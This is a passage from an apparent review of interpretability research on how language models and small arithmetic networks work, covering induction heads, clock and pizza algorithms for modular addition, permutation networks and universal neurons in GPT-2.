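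In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) report a result that may help explain why the two measures disagree. They removed 9% of the heads from models with about three billion weights and measured how much the loss rose at each position in a text. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads raised the loss less early on, but the increase grew with position.

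Subtracting one loss from another cancels any increase that is equal at both positions. In a hypothetical example, removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.1 and 0.3 nats. Only removing the induction heads changes the token-loss difference, which falls by 0.2, even though removing the function vector heads does more harm at both positions. In the ordinary model that Kapl and colleagues tested, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for later tokens. A head can therefore account for much of the token-loss difference without being the most useful head for predicting text late in a document.

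### Training a model not to copy

Ablating a finished model cannot show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads in Pythia began as induction heads. Strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Some heads lost their induction behaviour as they gained function vector behaviour, and none changed in the opposite direction. Induction may help heads develop function vector behaviour, or these heads may do several things at once, which would lower their induction scores.

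Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by suppressing copying during training. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it and the token before it had occurred together earlier in the text. An induction head could predict such tokens by copying, so leaving them out meant that training no longer rewarded this copying. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

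They trained an ordinary model and a suppressed one, each with a billion weights, and tested both on 34 tasks whose answers normally require more than copying. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that prevented this.

| Test | Ordinary model | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
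| Heads that ever exceeded 80% on prefix matching | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| 34 few-shot tasks, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 few-shot tasks, right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer never among the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, could repeat random tokens almost as well as the ordinary model. The loss of copying ability therefore came from which tokens the group left out, not how many.

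Few-shot learning still appeared, at about the same point in training as in the ordinary model. Function vector heads also formed and still mattered. In the sentence-level rows, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed when the right answer was missing from the examples, so some of its apparent few-shot ability was copying.

The suppressed model's lead in the stricter test may be partly an artefact of a tendency to avoid repetition, which helps when the right answer is never among the examples. Its training gave it little reason to repeat earlier text, and six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. It is safer to conclude that suppressing copying did no broad damage to few-shot learning.

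The suppressed model's token-loss difference got worse during training, while its few-shot accuracy stayed close to the ordinary model's. When the group measured the difference only at tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mainly from the model starting to copy.

The suppression left one strong prefix-matching head, which might be enough, just as BERT may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention. A stricter version of the training, which also left out near-repetitions, lowered random-token repetition by 89% relative to the ordinary model, compared with 66% for the main version. The resulting model did worse than the ordinary one on most of the standard tasks where the two differed significantly, but better on 16 of 26 such tasks when the right answer was never among the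 examples. The main results come from one seed, though two further seeds and a larger model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. The tasks were also hard for models of this size, so the comparison covers a fairly weak few-shot ability.

### Training a model to copy more

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added snippets to ordinary training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. A snippet came before about half the texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, using three seeds, and gave every version of a given size the same amount of compute.

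At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At a billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads. Sabry and Belz's claim that snippets reliably increase induction activity therefore does not hold at every size. Few-shot accuracy on standard benchmarks was almost the same with and without snippets. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did better when trained without them.

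They then removed the strongest induction head in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on the simpler tasks.

| Weights | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copy snippets: induction heads removed | With copy snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
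| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads, while the snippets produce redundant heads that are present but that the model uses less. The figures are noisy, however. Removing random heads from the smallest model improved its accuracy by 17%, and if we subtract the random-head result, the 0.5-billion-parameter model depends more on induction heads with the snippets (14.1 points) than without them (10.4).

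Sabry and Belz do not describe sparing function vector heads, so part of these drops may have come from removing heads that act as both induction and function vector heads. This could reconcile the drops with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads has little effect. It is more certain that extra practice at copying did not make models consistently better at few-shot learning.

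### Architectures that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model gets its depth. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second, a *depth-grown* model, began with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of its layers, after which the copies trained separately. The third, a *looped* model, had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice.

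Kapl and colleagues used the same exclusions as Yin and Steinhardt. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance and the token-loss difference both fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication, which suggests why it has so many strong ones.

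In all three models, removing function vector heads still reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. Greater reliance on induction heads therefore did not reverse the ranking that Yin and Steinhardt had found. The comparison covered only three models at one main size, so it cannot show how widely architectures vary.

### What eight models can settle

A researcher might instead use correlation to test whether models with stronger induction heads are better at few-shot learning, but with few models the result would be almost worthless. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) reports a similar problem in *Reading Without a Reader*, which examines whether a model's ability to compress text is separate from its ability to reason. The correlation across six models was −0.68 (p = 0.14), and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim.

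The usual approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation r across n independent models starts from

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), converted back to a correlation. For the six models, it runs from about −0.96 to 0.29.

A survey of eight models can estimate a correlation only imprecisely. If it found a rank correlation of 0.57 between the strength of induction heads and few-shot accuracy (p ≈ 0.14), the 95% interval from Fisher's z-transformation would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. That result would be compatible with a weak negative relation, no relation or a very strong positive one. With 34 independent models, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.29 to 0.76, but models that share a developer and training data are not independent, so the interval for 34 of them would be wider.

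When only a few models are available, repeating an intervention in each one is much more informative than correlating measurements across them. Yin and Steinhardt report that removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads in all 12 of their models. If each model were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 12 favouring function vector heads would be 1 in 4,096. The models come from three families, so their results aren't fully independent and the true odds are less extreme, but the evidence is still far stronger than a correlation across 12 models would be. They also claim that the gap widens with model size, which deserves less confidence because it relies on a comparison across models.

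### Which parts of the 2022 claim stand

Good evidence supports both the mechanism and its sudden appearance. Researchers outside the original group have found induction heads in several families of models. In Pythia, the strong induction heads appear after about two billion tokens, close to the period that Olsson and colleagues reported. The causal claim also holds for small models without MLPs, where induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference.

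Ablations in larger models have since confirmed that induction heads contribute to the token-loss difference, usually more than function vector heads do. These results do not show that induction heads produce most of the difference. Yin and Steinhardt also report that the gap in contribution between the two kinds of heads shrinks as models grow.

Evidence from models above about a billion weights goes against the broader claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning. Induction heads still matter when the answer can be copied from the prompt. Where suppressing copying made a significant difference on such tasks, it almost always made models worse. Function vector heads matter more when the model has to produce something new. Olsson and colleagues did not measure few-shot accuracy across their models, so these results cast more doubt on their extrapolation than on their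 data.

Models may still need some induction to develop function vector heads. Şahin and colleagues showed that the usual sudden onset of induction is unnecessary, but the model in which they suppressed induction still had one strong prefix-matching head. A stronger test would prevent every such head from forming while leaving previous-token heads intact, since a model may use the latter for other purposes.

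## How small networks learn modular addition

The random-token test for induction heads is an example of a *marker*, a quick measurement that researchers derive from a detailed account of a mechanism and then take in many models. Small networks that learn arithmetic are a good place to try this approach, because researchers know the right answer to every input and can test all of them. Even in these networks, researchers have disagreed about what their markers measure.

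### From numbers to angles

*Modular addition* works like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and the count starts again after 12. More generally, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition. The networks showed *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then learns to answer them quite suddenly. The researchers analyzed the trained networks and found that the networks had turned addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

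The group used this account to build *progress measures*, which track how much of the mechanism has formed at each checkpoint. These measures rose gradually while the network was still failing on new sums, so the mechanism was already forming before the sudden improvement. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

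To use angles, the network represents each number t as a point on a circle,

(cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/p

where k is a whole number that training settles on. An everyday clock has p = 12 and k = 1. Networks usually learn several circles with different values of k.

### The clock algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the *clock*. It finds the combined angle by multiplying coordinates. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, then

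cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 and 3, the points are (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.50), the point for 1 o'clock. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite on the clock, scores −1.

The multiplication is the hard part. Attention can do it, because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, but the neurons in these networks only add up their inputs and apply *ReLU*, which replaces negative totals with zero.

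### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with constant attention, which prevented it from multiplying in this way. It still learned to add modulo 59, using a method they call the *pizza*, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

The average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction 15°, half of the 30° for the answer, 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average is (−0.93, −0.25), in the direction 195°. The two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its average on that line, and each other answer has its own line. The network has to identify the nearest line, which is like finding which slice of a pizza the point is on.

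Doubling the direction does this, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, or 30° again. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute together. If the average point is (x, y), one version is

α = |x| − |y|, β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

score for c = α cos wc + β sin wc

| Pair | Distance of the average from the centre | Score for 1 (right) | Score for 12 (best wrong answer) |
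|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 0.97 | 0.768 | 0.683 |
| 10 and 3 | 0.26 | 0.206 | 0.183 |

The right answer scores highest both times, but by much less for 10 and 3, because those numbers are further apart on the circle. The pizza's scores contain a factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, that the clock's do not. For opposites such as 10 and 4, the average is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. A network can get round this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network only one circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, compared with all of them when it had six.

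"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared both formulas with the network's output when only one circle was active. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. This is good evidence that the network's output follows the pizza formula, though other internal steps could produce the same output.

### Two markers

To classify networks without taking each one apart, Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two markers.

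*Gradient symmetricity* measures whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way. For a pair (a, b) and an answer c, the researcher computes how the score for c changes when the point for a moves slightly (the gradient), does the same for b, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this cosine over many choices of a, b and c. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either has the same effect and the average is 1. In an ideal clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Differentiating the clock's formula gives a cosine of cos(w(a − b)) for each pair, which averages 0 over all pairs.

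*Distance irrelevance* measures whether the network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are:

q = (average spread of the scores among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

The spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the right answers score 9 and 11 for two pairs at one distance, and 1 and 3 for two pairs at another. The spread is 1 within each distance and 4.1 overall, so q is 0.24. Distance explains most of the variation, as expected in a pizza network.

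The constant-attention network scored 0.99 for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance. A network with ordinary attention scored 0.33 and 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treated the second network as a typical clock, although its gradient symmetricity is well above the 0 that an ideal clock would score.

### Varying the amount of attention

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks between these two extremes. They blended ordinary with constant attention,

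attention used = r × ordinary attention + (1 − r) × constant attention

and chose r at random between 0 and 1 for each run. They also varied the width of the network from 32 to 512. The project took 226 days of graphics-processor time, nearly all of which must have gone on training, since they computed gradient symmetricity from only 100 random combinations of inputs and answer.

The markers indicated pizzas at low values of r and clocks at high values. Wider networks switched to clocks at a higher r. The researchers suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention. Attention alone did not determine which algorithm a network learned, because after several tries they also found a pizza in a very wide network with fully ordinary attention.

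The markers changed gradually near the boundary, which suggested that some networks mix the two methods, perhaps by using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Zhong and colleagues did not analyze the internals of such a network to confirm this. The plots also leave out most of the networks. Among networks with perfect test accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the group did not work out in detail how these networks add.

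### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They compared four architectures. The appendix gives 703 trained networks for each architecture, but the main text gives 703 as the total. Two of the architectures were the extremes from the earlier study, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. One added the points for a and b before the first layer of neurons, and the other placed them side by side.

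The group studied all the neurons that use the same circle together, just before ReLU. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that each of these neurons computes roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the shifts determine the shape that the activations form over all pairs of inputs. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the activations depend only on the sum of the two points and form a disc, as in the pizza. If the two shifts are unrelated, the activations keep a and b separate and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the bare circle that the clock predicts.

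The networks with ordinary attention formed discs. One was a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, in which two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a group of neurons. Only the side-by-side architecture formed a torus. The group also recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly, and measured how far these distributions differed between architectures, on a scale where 0 means they are identical. Constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.02 to 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side architecture by 0.17 to 0.21.

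Some of the evidence against the group's view comes from its own tables. On gradient symmetricity, the difference between constant and ordinary attention was 0.775, which the group labels "very strong" in its tables, although it concludes in the text that the two are very close on every metric. The difference in distance irrelevance was smaller, at 0.21. However, the two architectures overlap on both metrics, so neither metric always distinguishes them. The group also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond to a + b directly, as the clock method requires. It trained its networks with different settings from those of Zhong and colleagues, who had shown that settings affect which method a network learns. The group's test of a published clock network helps answer that objection, but it covers only one network.

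The two groups also mean different things by an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues look at how the scores depend on the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the shape of the activations. The broadest claim of the re-analysis is that all four architectures turn a torus into a circle in different ways. This is hard to dispute but not very informative, because modular addition is itself a map from two angles to their sum. The narrower finding, that the first layer of a supposed clock mostly adds the two points, is a real problem for the original account. It also fits the gradient symmetricity of 0.33. The change Zhong and colleagues observed is probably real, but it may be a gradual separation of the neurons' two shifts rather than a switch between two algorithms.

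### Networks that multiply permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. A *permutation* is a reordering, and combining two permutations means applying one after the other. The order matters, since swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the reverse order gives CAB. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to combine any two has 14,400 possible inputs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on 40% of these pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The test pairs familiar permutations in new ways, so a network has to learn the rule to pass.

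*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. Each permutation g can be written as a matrix M(g), chosen so that M(a)M(b) is the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(a)M(b)M(c)⁻¹. The trace is highest when c is the right answer.

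In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort permutations into *cosets*, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 5. A neuron detects whether the combination of two permutations belongs to this set by adding two numbers. One depends on where the first permutation moves object 1, and the other on which position the second permutation moves to position 5.

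| Position between the two steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first permutation moves object 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| If the second permutation moves this position to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the first permutation moves object 1 to position 2 and the second moves position 2 to position 5, the numbers are 2 and −2. Their total is zero, which indicates that the combination moves object 1 to position 5. If the second permutation moves position 4 to position 5 instead, the total is 4, and the combination does not move object 1 to position 5. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network also needs partner neurons with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a position, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

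Both accounts predict much the same output. In the simplest version of the matrices, which contain only 0s and 1s, the trace is the number of objects that the candidate and the true combination put in the same position. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for a wrong one. A network that counts the cosets the candidate and the true combination share gets the same number. The correlation between outputs and traces that Chughtai and colleagues offered as evidence is therefore not enough to tell which account is right.

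Stander and colleagues also intervened in 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which does not set negative totals to zero, lowered the loss. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this last result.

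### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that neither account was complete. The same interventions gave results in the same direction on a network that the coset account could not fit. Like the fact edits that worked at almost any layer, these interventions could have shown that an explanation was wrong, but they were weak evidence that it was correct.

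They proposed a stricter test, which asks whether an explanation is good enough to guarantee that the network gives right answers.

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. For each input, calculate by how much the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the winning margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right.

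For example, if the right answer wins by 10 and the scores can differ by at most 6, the network is guaranteed to be right. If they can differ by 12, the network may still be right, but this isn't guaranteed. The share of guaranteed inputs is a lower limit on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, so the test is useful only if the explanation makes the calculation faster.

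Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. They could not derive an accuracy guarantee for any of them from the coset account, because it leaves too many of the weights unspecified. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not explain how the neurons multiply. In their own account, which combines the two, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned, and each neuron compares two vectors from this set. This account let them guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. It also explained why networks learn one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size, because the first needs only 25 neurons and the second needs 100.

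The new account gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. This is weak evidence against it, since the calculation may be too cautious. But when the group inspected these networks, many did depart from the account, for instance because some of the comparisons were missing. The dispute has therefore ended in a partial merger of the two views. Both earlier groups had described real properties of single neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together.

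### Errors that a marker inherits

In all 100 of those networks, each neuron used a single kind of matrix and followed cosets, which were the markers from the two earlier accounts. Anyone surveying the networks with either marker would have concluded that all of them used the mechanism that marker was meant to detect, but the best explanation so far covers only about half of them. Surveying more networks would not have corrected this error, because it came from the account behind the marker.

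The clock marker has the same weakness. The side-by-side networks had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so the markers would class them as clocks, even though they have no attention to multiply with and their activations form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the markers only detect whether a neuron's two shifts differ. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that the outputs of a network of this type were similar but not identical to a clock's, and left the question for later work.

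Surveys across checkpoints can go wrong in the same way. Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern that appeared early in a clock network's training and later faded. A progress measure based on the finished clock could fail to detect this pattern, and a researcher might conclude that the network had not yet learned anything useful.

A partial remedy is to take apart more networks after the survey, chosen from the middle of the marker's range and from architectures that played no part in designing it. Another is to test whether two networks share an algorithm without describing the algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then ask whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those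 of the other network. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each side, and

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of times that the network's own variant was closer. If the two networks share an algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and congruity is near 1. If the network's own variant always wins, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different algorithms that both sort the list averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorts and the other counts averaged 0.01. But the variants of each algorithm came from one original network, so they may have shared more than the algorithm. On the task of naming who received the milk, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored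 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies of the internals of both families.

The method still needs ablations to identify irrelevant components. It also compares algorithms by how similar their activations are. A high score for clock and pizza networks would therefore support the view of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, but it would not show that the networks use the same algorithm if an algorithm is defined by how its outputs depend on its inputs.

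## Which components recur when a language model is retrained

Researchers studying modular addition started with an account of one network and then looked for the same mechanism in others. Another approach is to work in the opposite order by retraining a language model with several random seeds, finding which components recur, and intervening on those. Recurrence alone does not show that a component does anything, but it helps researchers choose where to intervene and judge whether the result might hold for another copy of the model.

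### Matching neurons across five copies of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so they matched neurons by activity. They ran 100 million tokens of text through every copy and, for each neuron in the first copy, found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

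A strong best match is not enough, because the best of many thousands of neurons will correlate with almost anything to some degree. Two copies might also carry the same information but divide it among their neurons differently. The group therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons, and searched again:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

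If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.60. The group called a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

In the larger GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and the share depends heavily on it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search in small GPT-2 models three-quarters of the way through training, and 11.3% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

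The share is low at any of these thresholds, even though the copies had the same architecture and training data. Models that differ in more than their seeds would probably have fewer neurons in common. The copies may still hold the same information in combinations of neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss but a score for whole representations could detect.

### What the recurring neurons respond to

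Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to find out what the universal neurons respond to. Each test labels every token with a yes-or-no property, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. Suppose that 10% of tokens contain a digit, and that a neuron's activation has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 on those tokens, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 on the rest. The weighted average of the variances within the two groups is 0.19 and the total variance is 2.44, so the label explains 92% of the total.

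Most of the universal neurons that the group could classify belonged to a few families:

- Token neurons respond to one word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond to a letter and to tokens that begin with it. The group found these for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
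- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals or verb forms.
- Topic neurons respond to subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.

Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that detect one specific thing. Many had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the start of a text. Because of this redundancy, ablating a neuron can fail to reveal its role.

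### Interventions on confidence and attention

The output weights of a neuron in a late layer show which tokens it makes more or less likely. One neuron lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Such suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so a researcher who looked only at correlations would conclude that they promote these tokens. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons moderate plausible but uncertain guesses.

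The group intervened on two other kinds of neuron. The first was puzzling because it had large weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. The group explained this by *layer normalization*, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the model makes its prediction. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction no token uses, everything else becomes smaller after rescaling.

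For example, suppose the useful part of the hidden state has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then 5, so rescaling leaves the useful part at three-fifths of the size it would otherwise have had. If the scores of two candidate tokens were 2 apart, they are now 1.2 apart, and the probability of the higher-scoring token falls from 88% to 77%. The order of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident.

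Gurnee and colleagues fixed this *entropy neuron* at a range of values and compared the effects with those of fixing 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values made the model's predictions less certain but barely changed the rank of the correct token. A second neuron, which writes in almost the opposite direction, made predictions more certain. The smaller GPT-2 had a similar pair. They caution that fixing a neuron's value does not show that the model normally uses the neuron to express uncertainty. In some cases, a higher value made predictions more certain.

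The second kind of neuron seems to switch attention heads off. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful to it. Many heads then attend to the start marker, from which they copy very little. When the group removed one layer-4 neuron's contribution to the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

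These experiments are good evidence about what particular neurons can do, but the group chose those neurons for their unusual weights rather than for a high excess correlation, and did most of the interventions in one copy of the model. Most of the neurons that recurred therefore had no causal test.

### Do recurring components matter more?

Nandan and colleagues studied five copies of the smaller GPT-2 at three checkpoints and found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Setting all the universal neurons to zero at once changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting the non-universal ones to zero changed them very little.

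The second result is hard to believe if it means that the researchers removed about 94% of the neurons with almost no effect. If they instead removed a smaller sample, the paper does not explain how they chose it. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so removing them would disturb a model more even if recurrence had nothing to do with importance. A better control would be to remove non-universal neurons that are in the same layers and have weights of similar size.

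*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention heads recur less closely in some layers than in others. The researchers retrained 26 small configurations of GPT-type models, most of them 50 times each. For every head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy, then averaged these best-match similarities over copies. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. This measure cannot be negative, so a similarity of 0.70 indicates a weaker match than a correlation of 0.70 would.

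Bali and colleagues report that in deeper layers, the heads that recurred least were more important to the model than others in their layer. This suggests that researchers who study only recurring components may miss some that matter a great deal in each model. The result does not directly contradict Nandan and colleagues, because heads and neurons are different components.

The same study used a correlation to choose an intervention in training. Layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) were less stable across copies, so the group retrained the models with AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the other updates. The heads became substantially more stable. This supports the idea that growing weights cause instability, though weight decay also changes much else in a model.

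### Five ways to be the same component

Trott distinguishes five things researchers may mean when they say that two models have "the same" head. The table shows how each meaning applies to heads that attend to the previous token.

| Sense | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have a head that does this |
| Developmental | The head forms after about two billion tokens in both |
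| Positional | The head is halfway through the layers in both |
| Relational | The head supplies an induction head in a later layer in both |
| Configurational | The head's weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights in both |

Trott regards only the first as strictly necessary. The others strengthen the case that two components are the same. Two components can match in some senses but not others.

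Trott found that the timing of previous-token heads was much more regular than their position. Trott took the highest previous-token score in each of the 576 saved Pythia models, and a single curve based only on training step explained 95% of the variance in that score. The score rose at around 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens. In the smallest models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their relative depth was not very consistent across model sizes.

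Every model's score starts low, rises and then levels off, so one curve was bound to fit them all fairly well, and the 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The models also share a batch size and a learning-rate schedule, which could have set the timing of the rise. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the rate at which representations changed roughly followed that schedule, peaking near step 2,000, when the initial increase in the learning rate ends. However, induction heads formed after a similar number of tokens in another developer's models, so the schedule is probably not the whole explanation.

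Averages can also hide irregular timing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a model masters different examples of the same task at different points in training. In a copying task, most copies of Pythia-410M still relied on many of the same attention heads across examples.

Trott also argues that researchers who make a claim about one model should state which population of models it covers. A claim about a mechanism found in GPT-2 might cover only that set of weights, or also models with other seeds, sizes or training data, and each version needs different evidence. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to make sense of the results, even if automated tools could soon analyse every new model separately. That is true for science, but a developer who only wants to check one model could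 manage without such a theory if the tools were reliable.

### A responsible layer that moves with the seed

Trott's study recorded attention without intervening, but in *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) combined recording with intervention to study how Pythia models identify which sense of a word is meant. For example, "lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott measured how far apart a model's activations for "lamb" were in pairs of sentences, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

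In the main release of the smallest model, attention from the ambiguous word to the word before it rose in two layer-3 heads at about the time performance improved. Rivière and Trott then disabled these heads by setting their query and key weights to zero, and did the same to two other heads in the layer as a control. Averaged over training, disabling the chosen heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original performance than disabling the control heads did. In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, disabling six chosen heads had a tiny effect that disappeared in the best-performing layer.

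A further test changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb" to check what the two heads were tracking. One head still attended to "friendly". The other attended to "of", so it was mainly following the previous token.

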